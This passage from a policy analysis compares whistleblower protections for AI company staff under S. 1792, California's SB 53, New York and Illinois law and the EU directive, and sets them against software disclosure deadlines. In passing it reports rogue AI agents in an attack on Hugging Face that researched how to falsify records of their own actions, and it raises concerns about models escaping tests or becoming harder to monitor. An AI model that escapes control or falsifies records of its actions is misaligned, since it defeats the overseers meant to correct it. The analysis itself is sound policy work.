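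Ganz and Koch do not ask for public disclosure to be protected. They acknowledge that international standards recommend such protection for urgent or grave dangers and for wrongdoing that nobody addresses, but they call it "unprecedented in the US". That is an overstatement, because the statute MacLean relied on can protect a federal employee who talks to a reporter. The claim is more plausible as a judgement about what Congress might accept for private companies.

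### Who opposes the bill?

Very few people have publicly opposed the bill. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial resistance from industry in June 2025. They noted that two commentators usually wary of regulation, Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Dean Ball, had reacted favourably to a similar proposal in California. The Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written in support of the bill, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology. No AI company or security agency appears to have published a security or trade-secret argument against S. 1792.

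Wilson and colleagues say that corporations often raise the trade secret objection to whistleblower laws in general, but they name no company that has raised it against this bill. They reply that few whistleblowers are known to have damaged a company by revealing its secrets, and that in those cases the secrets were part of the wrongdoing. They give the example of Theranos, whose employees revealed that its blood tests did not work. Wilson and colleagues are campaigning for the bill and did not attempt a systematic count, so this is weak evidence that such harm is rare. Their reply is stronger when applied to S. 1792, because the bill does not protect disclosures to competitors or newspapers.

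The lack of opposition may not mean much. Companies have little reason to attack a bill that has not had a hearing, and they can make their case to lawmakers in private. Obernolte co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill in 2025, but the draft he released with Trahan a year later left out that bill's danger and security clauses. Someone may have objected to the clauses, or the drafters may have thought the new federal duties made them unnecessary.

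## California's SB 53: reports to the state and redacted publications

While Grassley's bill is still in committee, California already has a narrower law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets some employees report dangers to the state confidentially. It also requires large developers to publish safety documents, but allows them to redact parts first.

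### Who may report, and about what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That should include people who test models for dangerous abilities. It probably also includes people who secure model weights, because some thefts of weights count as critical safety incidents. An engineer who makes models faster is probably not covered, and an independent contractor is not covered because they are not an employee.

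The employer must be a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer's safety staff can also report dangers from its smaller general-purpose models, since the whistleblower chapter refers to any "foundation model".

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The second category sounds like the danger test in Grassley's bill, but the reference to catastrophic risk makes it much narrower. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count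 as damage. The model must also do one of these things in the incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The employee may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list. A company may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports. If it punishes an employee for making one, the employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the punishment would scare colleagues out of speaking up. The rules on proof are much the same as those in Grassley's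 bill.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must send whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone the report accuses. Saunders wanted something similar when he explained the Right to Warn letter, but in his version every board member received the report at once. Because SB 53 allows a quarter between updates to the board, a warning about next week's product launch could reach directors after the launch.

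An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore have no protection under SB 53 if the company identifies them.

### Legal practices that fall outside

SB 53 outlaws some risky conduct that was previously legal. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee, including one who is not a "covered employee" under SB 53, can report violations of these duties under California's general whistleblower statute. SB 53's own whistleblower protection matters most when no rule has been broken, but its thresholds exclude many of these cases.

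Harm that builds up across many users is one example. A chatbot that harmed a thousand children in separate conversations would not meet the single-incident requirement. The OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026 had raised concerns about child safety. To be protected, she would have needed a violation of some other law.

It is less clear whether SB 53 would protect an employee who reported a design that makes a model harder to monitor, as critics feared with Astra. Less readable reasoning makes it easier for a model to evade its developer's control, but the employee would have to connect this to a specific danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could answer that it had other safeguards. Reporting would be much easier if the company's framework promised a certain standard of monitoring and the company broke that promise.

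SB 53 protects reports of weak security unevenly. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, so an employee who finds them on an unprotected server may be able to report a violation. The law requires no similar description for algorithmic secrets. Someone who wrote a memo like Aschenbrenner's would therefore have better protection for its concerns about weights than for those about algorithmic secrets.

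### What happens to a report

An employee's report may contain material that would be dangerous if made public, so SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can request state documents. The exemption does not mention reports that other employees make under the general statute, so the state would need another ground to withhold those.

The Attorney General may still share an exempt report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. This is a sensible compromise, since an official who can't share a report may be unable to act on it. But it relies on the Attorney General's judgement, and SB 53 does not require anyone with technical expertise to read the report first.

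Bullock and Arnold (2025) had asked for more in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft AI policy report that the state had commissioned. They proposed a secure government hotline or office to receive AI whistleblowers' disclosures, with procedures for processing, sharing and acting on them. They argued that this would make companies' secrets less likely to leak and give employees someone ready to use what they reported. They warned that without a clear chain of command, officials might ignore critical information or fail to get it to the right people.

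The legislature adopted only part of this. It let covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline instead of creating an office for their reports. It assigned the Office of Emergency Services to receive companies' reports of critical safety incidents and their confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a need to know. SB 53 sets no such rule for employees' reports, which may be just as sensitive.

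An employee could also send a warning to the wrong office. The Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports from the public, so it would be a reasonable choice, but SB 53 does not protect disclosures made to it. The general statute would help only if the warning concerned a violation of law. The Attorney General also has no deadline to reply, while the company must send monthly updates on internal reports. An employee who distrusts the company and goes to the state may therefore hear less than one who reports internally.

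### What companies may remove

The public learns about safety at these companies mainly from the documents they have to publish. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

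A developer may redact these documents if "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Some redactions are easy to defend, such as removing the prompts from a biological weapons test or a map of the servers that hold the model weights.

The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the developer can do so without defeating the redaction's purpose, and the developer must keep the full text for five years. The law does not say who may read the full text or how anyone can challenge a redaction. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and an unnecessary redaction arguably makes a document non-compliant. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company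 large enough to face it.

The Attorney General would first have to suspect that something was wrong, and SB 53's whistleblower protections can help bring an improper redaction to light. Suppose a company removes the result of a failed test and calls it a trade secret. A safety researcher who knows what the passage said, and reasonably believes that the cut was unnecessary, can tell the Attorney General with protection under SB 53. The federal trade secret immunity should also apply. The Attorney General could then compare the redacted and unredacted versions without the public seeing the test or its method.

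### The dispute over trade secrets

Two weeks before Newsom signed the law, Hattingh warned that exceptions like this one could defeat its purpose. The warning concerned draft bills in four states, but California's final text kept the features Hattingh criticised. The public is supposed to learn how a company tests for catastrophic risks, but trade secret law protects testing procedures, so a company can remove the passage readers need and still comply fully. The exception is also no weaker when the danger is greater.

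Other companies may stretch the exception to cover doubtful claims. Hattingh argues that the drafts gave nobody a way to test those claims, and so in effect presumed that each redaction was valid.

Hattingh proposed barring companies from withholding a trade secret that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Companies would also have to send their redactions and the reasons for them to the Attorney General, who could challenge them after hearing from the company. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge trade secret claims and let members of the public petition it to do so.

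Hattingh's other reason for acting early is constitutional. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* concerned a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish data about pesticides. The Supreme Court sided with Monsanto on data it had submitted while the agency was promising secrecy, because the company could reasonably expect the promise to hold, but not on data it had submitted after the promise ended. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and struck down a law on publishing cigarette ingredients, even though no official had promised secrecy. The court thought that a long tradition of leaving tobacco companies alone had created the expectation. If California allows AI companies to withhold every trade secret for ten years, they may be able to make the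 same argument.

There is still a good case for the exception. Hattingh accepts that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets and that there are strong reasons for the law to protect them. Anyone can read a published framework, including competitors and foreign intelligence services, so the reasons for letting a regulator read a training method do not apply to publishing it. Forced publication would also put a company that invented a better safety test at a disadvantage, because its rivals could copy the test for free. This might be good for safety in the short run, but companies would have less reason to invent better tests.

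Companies can also keep a secret out of their frameworks without redacting anything, because they write the frameworks themselves and decide how much detail to include. If California abolished the redaction exception, a careful lawyer would probably replace a specific paragraph with a vague one, which the company would not have to justify. With a visible redaction, readers can at least see that something is missing. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 understated AI's boost to research in a sentence that had no visible gap for readers to question.

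Hattingh's proposal would not endanger the public much, because companies could still redact hazardous details on grounds of public safety or national security. But those grounds could also undermine the proposal, because a company that could no longer call a training method a trade secret might say that China would benefit from reading about it, which is often true. The Attorney General would need the power to review every kind of redaction, and advisers who can tell a real security risk from a commercial one. The right to review is therefore more important than the public interest exception, although Hattingh ranks the exception higher.

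### The first year

The attack on Hugging Face happened in SB 53's seventh month. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers this a mistake. The gap is partly due to the law's definitions. Losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, and METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions. But that category requires materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, so it was at best debatable whether OpenAI had to report the attack under it.

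The law is more generous to employees, because they can report a danger before anything happens. An OpenAI safety researcher who feared in June 2026 that agents would escape from a test could have argued that a larger escape might cause $1 billion in damage. The company could have called this speculation then, but it would have a harder time doing so now.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026). Requiring companies to report more incidents would give the state more information, but would not by itself protect any additional employees.

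The most detailed study of how to carry out the law is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. It calls for California to get enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to evaluate models. Several contributors have since changed jobs, and the group now includes employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, which gives it unusual expertise and some conflicts of interest.

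The study's title does not describe the redaction rules well. Companies decide which redactions are necessary, and verification depends on an Attorney General who has no stated right to see the full text. Reports from staff at least give the state information that the company did not choose.

Official figures on those reports do not appear to have been published yet. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for incidents. The Attorney General's totals will include only the staff reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so unread reports will not be counted. A low number would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the companies are careful, that few employees qualify, or that those who do are afraid to report.

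Critics think few employees qualify for protection because of changes made shortly before the final vote. *Senate Bill No. 53* had looked broader in April 2025, when Bullock and Arnold described the draft as protecting AI employees who disclosed "critical risks". According to a September analysis for the California Assembly, the latest amendments were printed only the week before, and some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill, while two business groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. Legislators also dropped a plan, described in an earlier Assembly analysis, for annual outside audits starting in 2030.

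Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Luskin's *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) still credited the law with protecting internal reports, providing a secure channel and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

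"Illusion" is too strong a word for a law that protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken a rule. But the critics are right that it protects too few employees, and secrecy is a weak reason to limit protection to safety staff. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger to the Attorney General reveals no more to the public than a safety researcher who does the same. Protecting more employees would give the state more reports to read and store, but that is a reason to improve the office that handles them, not to limit who is protected.

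### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws, which take full or partial effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that required transparency is the right way to start regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The three laws let companies redact text on the same grounds, but they differ in whom they protect and who checks the redactions.

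| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special protection for AI staff | Safety staff | None | Safety staff, from 2027 |
| State recipients named in that protection | Attorney General | None | Attorney General and the emergency management agency |
| Grounds for removing text | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same |
| Outside auditor who sees the full text | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |

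New York had planned to protect more people than California does. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version of its RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the company or the Attorney General. The amended version of March 2026 removed these protections, along with a requirement for annual audits. Employees in New York can still use the state's general labour law, which protects reports to a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but they will not get an anonymous channel.

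New York did create the kind of office Bullock and Arnold wanted, inside its Department of Financial Services. Cooley notes that the department already handles cyber incident reports from the companies it supervises. The new office will receive incident reports and risk summaries from AI developers and can write further rules. If it added procedures for reports from employees, it could become a better recipient for them than California's hotline.

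The Illinois General Assembly copied California's whistleblower section almost word for word in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois version improved one detail by adding the agency that receives incident reports to the list of protected recipients. The section matters less in Illinois than in California because Illinois's general statute already lets any employee report to the government a substantial and specific danger, without a threshold of 50 casualties.

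The more important difference is that each year a large developer must hire an independent auditor with no financial interest in the company, and give the auditor the full text of every document it has published in redacted form. The company may require the auditor to read the documents on its premises, forbid copies and limit note-taking. This answers much of the security objection, because someone outside the company can check whether a redaction conceals hazardous information or something embarrassing, without taking the text away. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, although the payment can't depend on the result.

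State officials may see less than the auditor does. The company must publish the audit report but can redact it first, and the Attorney General and the agency have a right only to the redacted version. If the auditor concludes that a redaction was unjustified, the company could try to redact part of the auditor's explanation as a trade secret.

The Illinois act also contains what looks like a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports made "under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower protections are in Section 20, and Section 30 concerns how the act relates to other laws. A judge would probably read the exemption as the legislators intended. Until one does, or the legislators correct the number, an employee who reports hazardous details to the state cannot be sure that this exemption will keep the report from the public.

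## Deadlines before publication: the EU directive and software vulnerabilities

California's Attorney General has no deadline for answering an employee who reports a danger under SB 53, and the employee gains no further protection if the office does nothing. Two older systems keep a report confidential at first but let it become public if nobody acts in time. They are the European Union's whistleblower law and the policies that security researchers follow when they find a flaw in someone else's software.

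### How a report moves through the EU system

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) obliges member states to write minimum protections into their own laws. These protections must cover employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and people who have left the company, a longer list than the one in Grassley's bill. To qualify, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU rules in a field the directive covers.

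A report can pass through three stages:

1. **The company.** Firms with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel. The firm has seven days to acknowledge a report, and three months from then to tell the employee what it has done or plans to do, and why.
2. **A public authority.** It also has seven days to acknowledge the report. It must respond within three months, or six "in duly justified cases". An authority that lacks the power to deal with a report must forward it to one that has it, which spares employees some of the guesswork they face in the United States.
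3. **The public.** Article 15 protects publication if an authority has received the report and no "appropriate action" has followed in time.

Employees may report directly to an authority without first telling their company, but they must normally go to an authority before going public. This is stricter than the last-resort principle in the Right to Warn letter, under which Saunders's hypothetical employee could talk to a reporter once her company had ignored her for 30 days. In the EU, her company's silence alone would not normally entitle her to do so.

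The letter did not address what happens when a company replies promptly that it has considered the risk and accepts it. A reply alone is not enough under Article 15, which requires appropriate action. But closing a case counts as follow-up under the directive, so an authority could argue that it investigated and rightly closed the case. A court would decide who was right only after the employee had published.

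An employee can also go public without waiting in two situations. One is when the employee reasonably believes that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. The other is when reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or is unlikely to succeed in the particular case, for example because the company may destroy evidence or the authority is colluding with it.

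The danger exception could apply to many warnings about AI, since people who fear catastrophe from AI nearly always fear irreversible damage. But the warning must also be linked to a breach. Jacob Coxon named no rule that the AI companies had broken or undermined, so the exception would not have covered him.

### Lawful conduct and dangerous details

The directive defines a breach as an act that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. This covers some risky practices that are legal. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. If a company meets the wording of that requirement with a one-week test that its own staff consider too short to find anything, an employee could argue that the test defeats the requirement's purpose, even if no provision sets a minimum length.

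The argument depends on an existing rule, so an employee who discovers a danger that EU legislators never considered has no rule whose purpose they can cite. The danger test in Grassley's bill does not require a rule. The European Court of Human Rights went further than the directive in Halet's case by accepting that disclosing lawful conduct can deserve protection.

The directive protects the disclosure of trade secrets more broadly than American law does. US federal immunity covers only confidential disclosures, but an EU employee who meets the conditions of Article 15 can reveal a trade secret to the public without liability. The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that revealing it was necessary to expose the breach. An authority that receives a trade secret may use or disclose it only as far as proper follow-up requires. A nondisclosure agreement cannot remove these rights.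 If a company dismisses someone who has made a report, the court presumes retaliation unless the company proves that it had good grounds.

The necessity test addresses part of Achiam's objection to the Right to Warn letter, because it limits what employees can release as well as when. Nobody needs to publish model weights to show that a company skipped a test. The test is less reliable for hazardous technical detail. If a company denies that its model gives useful advice on biological weapons, an employee might reasonably think that publishing the advice is the only way to prove the company wrong. Necessity depends on what it takes to expose the breach, and the test doesn't require separately weighing what readers could do with the proof.

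The directive leaves national rules on classified information untouched, so employees cannot use it to publish state secrets. This exclusion covers only material that a government has classified. Weapons advice that a commercial model produces during a company's own test will often be dangerous but unclassified. A legislator who wanted to adapt Article 15 for AI would have to exclude such material explicitly.

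### How the directive applies to the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, a single sentence reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the European Commission's warning that employees who broke a nondisclosure agreement to report a breach had no legal protection against retaliation until the article took effect on 2 August 2026. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, adds that EU law on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security already protected some reports.

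Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Omnibus did not amend Article 87, so the protection for whistleblowers began on time. But until a duty applies, an employee will struggle to show that a company has breached it.

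The delay matters less at the leading AI companies because it did not cover the duties of providers of general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests to model providers three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

A larger gap concerns models not yet on the market. The version of the AI Act in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, except testing in real-world conditions. Many of the worries employees have described concern this period, including the fear that unreleased models might escape their test environments. An employee could still report a breach that is "very likely to occur", for instance because a company plans to release a model it has barely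 tested. Employees could also rely on EU rules about network security.

Geography also limits the protection, because the directive works through the laws of member states. An engineer in Paris or Dublin can rely on it, but French or Irish law would be unlikely to prevent the dismissal of an engineer in San Francisco, even one who had sent the AI Office a useful report.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

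Bullock and Arnold wanted California to set up a secure government channel for AI disclosures. The EU's AI Office opened one in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider, including contractors and shareholders, can use it to write in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox that lets the office ask anonymous senders questions, such as what a document means. Investigators often cannot do this with anonymous reports. If the company later identifies the sender, the directive still protects that person.

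According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 working days whether the matter falls within its powers. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Only certain staff can open the reports.

The Omnibus also gave the office powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can demand access to these systems, search premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and bring in outside experts. A company may have to pay up to 5 percent of its average daily income for each day it refuses to comply.

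It is less clear whether the office has enough people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has 36 people. It would be risky for an employee to publish at once under the exception for a low prospect of success, on the assumption that so small a unit will never get to the report. The exception depends on the particular circumstances of the case, and a general shortage of staff affects every case.

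### From first report to permitted publication

Suppose an engineer in the Paris office of an AI company believes the company evaluated a model on sale in Europe so hastily that it defeated the purpose of the AI Act. The engineer makes a first report on Monday 7 September 2026, and everyone uses the full time allowed. The directive does not say when the authority's three months begin, so the dates below follow a European Parliament summary, which counts from the end of the seven-day acknowledgement period.

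| Step | Company first | Straight to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Company receives the report | 7 September 2026 | |
| Company acknowledges it | 14 September | |
| Company's answer is due | 14 December | |
| Authority receives the report | 15 December | 7 September 2026 |
| Authority acknowledges it | 22 December | 14 September |
| Authority's answer is due | 22 March 2027, or 22 June in a justified case | 14 December, or 14 March 2027 in a justified case |
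| Engineer may publish if no appropriate action has followed | 23 March or 23 June 2027 | 15 December 2026 or 15 March 2027 |

The shortest route takes 99 days and the longest takes 289. An engineer does not have to wait for the company's answer before approaching the authority, and could save three months by writing to both on the same day. The AI Office counts its first week in working days, which would add two days here. Relying on the office alone also leaves a small legal doubt. The directive protects people who report to EU bodies as if they had reported to a national authority, but Article 15 refers to the chapter on national authorities. A careful engineer would therefore also inform a national authority.

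Customers would be using the model throughout this time. If the engineer is right about the tests, a wait of 14 weeks or more leaves the public exposed to whatever the tests missed, and the company may replace the model before anyone outside learns of the problem. The wait does give officials a chance to obtain the test records before publicity alerts the company, but an engineer who reported internally has already alerted it.

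### Forty-five days and ninety days

Security researchers have used deadlines for much longer. A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for example to read files on someone else's computer. A researcher who finds one tells the vendor (the maker of the software) privately and sets a date for publishing the details. The vendor is supposed to write a patch, a small update that removes the flaw, before that date. If the vendor does nothing, the researcher publishes anyway.

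In October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security organisation at Carnegie Mellon University, promised to publish every vulnerability 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed, except in extenuating circumstances (CERT/CC 2000). Its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps both the deadline and the exception. The center may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard. It may also decide not to publish. Before publication, it tells vendors, trusted experts and sometimes the operators of critical infrastructure at risk. When it publishes, it includes the vendor's statement, even if the vendor disagrees with its assessment.

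The center says a limit shorter than 45 days would not produce faster repairs, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. It says unlimited secrecy would not work either, because frustrated researchers would publish on their own to force the vendor to act, often including a working attack. The same could happen in AI, where an employee with no promising official channel may take a whole file to a journalist.

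When the center announced its rule, the security expert Alan Paller objected to the compromise. He told Government Technology that waiting "plays into the hands of the bad guys", who did not need 45 days. If attackers already know about a flaw, secrecy mostly keeps it from the people who could defend themselves.

Project Zero, a security research team that Google set up in 2014, popularized a longer deadline. Under its *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and the team then waited another 30 days before publishing details so that users had time to install it. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, the team would publish the details on day 77. A vendor that missed the deadline could ask for up to 14 more days if a patch was nearly ready. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

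### Does the threat of publication speed up repairs?

Project Zero thought deadlines made vendors patch faster. Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy* quoted the team in 2020 as having seen big improvements in how quickly vendors patched serious vulnerabilities, with 97.7 percent of its reports fixed within the deadline. Vendors could usually meet the deadline, then, but without a comparison group of similar flaws that had no deadline, we can't tell how many would have been just as quick without the threat of publication. Vendors may also have moved quickly because reports from Google's best researchers were unusually clear and hard to dismiss.

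Fixing one flaw quickly can also delay the repair of a worse one. When Project Zero consulted vendors about shorter deadlines in 2026, the vendors warned that engineers would fix the flaws with a publication date first, even if other flaws were more severe. An AI company facing a deadline might likewise spend a month on the concern an employee is about to publish and neglect a worse danger that nobody has reported.

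Publishing a flaw can also do harm by helping attackers, though less if they were likely to find it themselves. For most of the past two decades, researchers could reasonably assume that a bug they had found would stay unknown to others for months, and that attackers would need time to work out from a patch what it fixed.

### How AI shortened the deadlines in 2026

Both assumptions have failed. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security researcher Himanshu Anand's argument that someone who finds a bug is no longer likely to be the only one to have spotted it. For this reason, two organisations changed their policies within four days of each other in November 2026.

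| | Earlier policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's deadline | 90 days for a patch | 90 days from 13 November 2026, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Project Zero's wait after a patch | 30 days | No separate wait |
| Anthropic's deadline | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest |
| Anthropic's wait after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

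Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that Project Zero will now publish on the set day whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Attackers can use AI to study a patch and build an attack almost immediately, so withholding the details after the patch is out creates "a false sense of secrecy". The team also now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate with each vendor over whether a repair counts. The remaining exceptions cover flaws that attackers already exploit, details that others have published, requests from the vendor to publish early, and rare cases such as Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer chips.

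Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives similar reasons but draws different conclusions. The company still waits after a patch before publishing, which makes sense only if a patch does not reveal everything to everyone at once. It treats severe flaws more urgently, while Silvanovich argues that severity has no effect on whether attackers will find a flaw. Anthropic also agrees to longer timelines for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. Its seven-day limit for flaws under active attack stays the same.

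Neither announcement includes a figure for how often several people find the same flaw, so outsiders cannot check whether 30 days is better than 45. Shortening the deadline is easier to defend than the exact number of days. If an attacker with a good AI model can find the flaw next week, a vendor that takes three months to fix it leaves its users exposed for most of that time, even if everyone who already knows about the flaw keeps it secret.

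The deadlines have also been harder to enforce than they appear. Anthropic disclosed that some of its reports of high-severity and critical flaws had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The number of flaws probably contributed to the delay. In May, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, noted that an AI model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, over 99 percent of which had no patch when the news came out. Publishing all of them on schedule would have put many users at risk, but a deadline has no effect if an organisation publishes none of the flaws that pass it.

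Any office that receives reports about AI could face the same problem. If AI companies' own agents begin to flag dangers, or many employees report after a scandal, an office with a few dozen staff may miss every deadline at once. Under Article 15, each missed deadline would permit another employee to publish.

### Which information can a deadline release?

A deadline works well for software because the vendor can make publication safe by fixing the flaw, which is what the researcher wants. The details help attackers before the patch, but once users have installed it, publishing them does little harm and teaches other programmers what to avoid. Unrepaired security weaknesses fit this pattern most closely of the five kinds of information an AI insider might reveal. A company can also repair its own servers without waiting for millions of customers to install a patch.

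The comparison with software is weaker if the company misses the deadline. When Project Zero publishes an unpatched flaw in a phone, the owner can switch off the affected feature. The public can do nothing about a flaw in the server that holds a model's weights, and the company can never recover weights stolen through it. Once the deadline has passed, the employee should be free to say publicly that the company has left a serious weakness open for months, but should share the route to the weights only with officials who can order a repair. Those officials would need to act faster than the directive requires, since its six months is about six times as long as Anthropic will soon allow for a severe flaw.

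Deadlines suit facts about a company's conduct for a different reason. If an employee reports that a safety test took one week, a delay before publication gives an authority time to check whether the report is true and to act before customers or investors react. Keeping the report secret doesn't protect anyone from attack, so the deadline can be short, and the employee loses little except time by waiting.

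Hazardous technical detail needs to be divided into prompts that trick a model into giving weapons advice and the advice itself. Such a prompt resembles a software flaw, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can block it. Someone could then publish the prompt with less risk, after checking that it does not work on other companies' models. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the company cannot repair their copies, so delaying publication does not help. The advice is more hazardous, because laboratory steps for making a pathogen work just as well after the company has repaired its model. Anthropic can allow more time for a flaw that is hard to fix, but extra time would not make these steps safe to publish.

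A training method also keeps its value after the company has answered the complaint. Suppose an employee reports a method like the one in Astra, and the authority does nothing for six months. Publishing the method would punish the company but might also spread the practice. Secrecy about a method loses value as rivals catch up, but how fast that happens doesn't depend on how long an official takes to reply. The employee can publish the finding that people can no longer monitor the model properly, and leave the method out. Model weights contain no finding that could be published separately, and an employee should not release them however long the authority takes.

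An AI law could therefore attach the deadline to a short public notice and keep the file confidential. Project Zero has tried something similar in a trial that Willis (2025) announced. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces the report and names the vendor and product, but withholds the technical details. An AI regulator could announce after 30 days that it has an open report about biological testing of a named model, and after 90 days whether the company has satisfied the regulator. Journalists and legislators would then know what to ask about. The notice would carry the same risks as any public warning about a named model. It could also damage a company whose employee was mistaken, so the regulator would have to check that a report was plausible before naming anyone.
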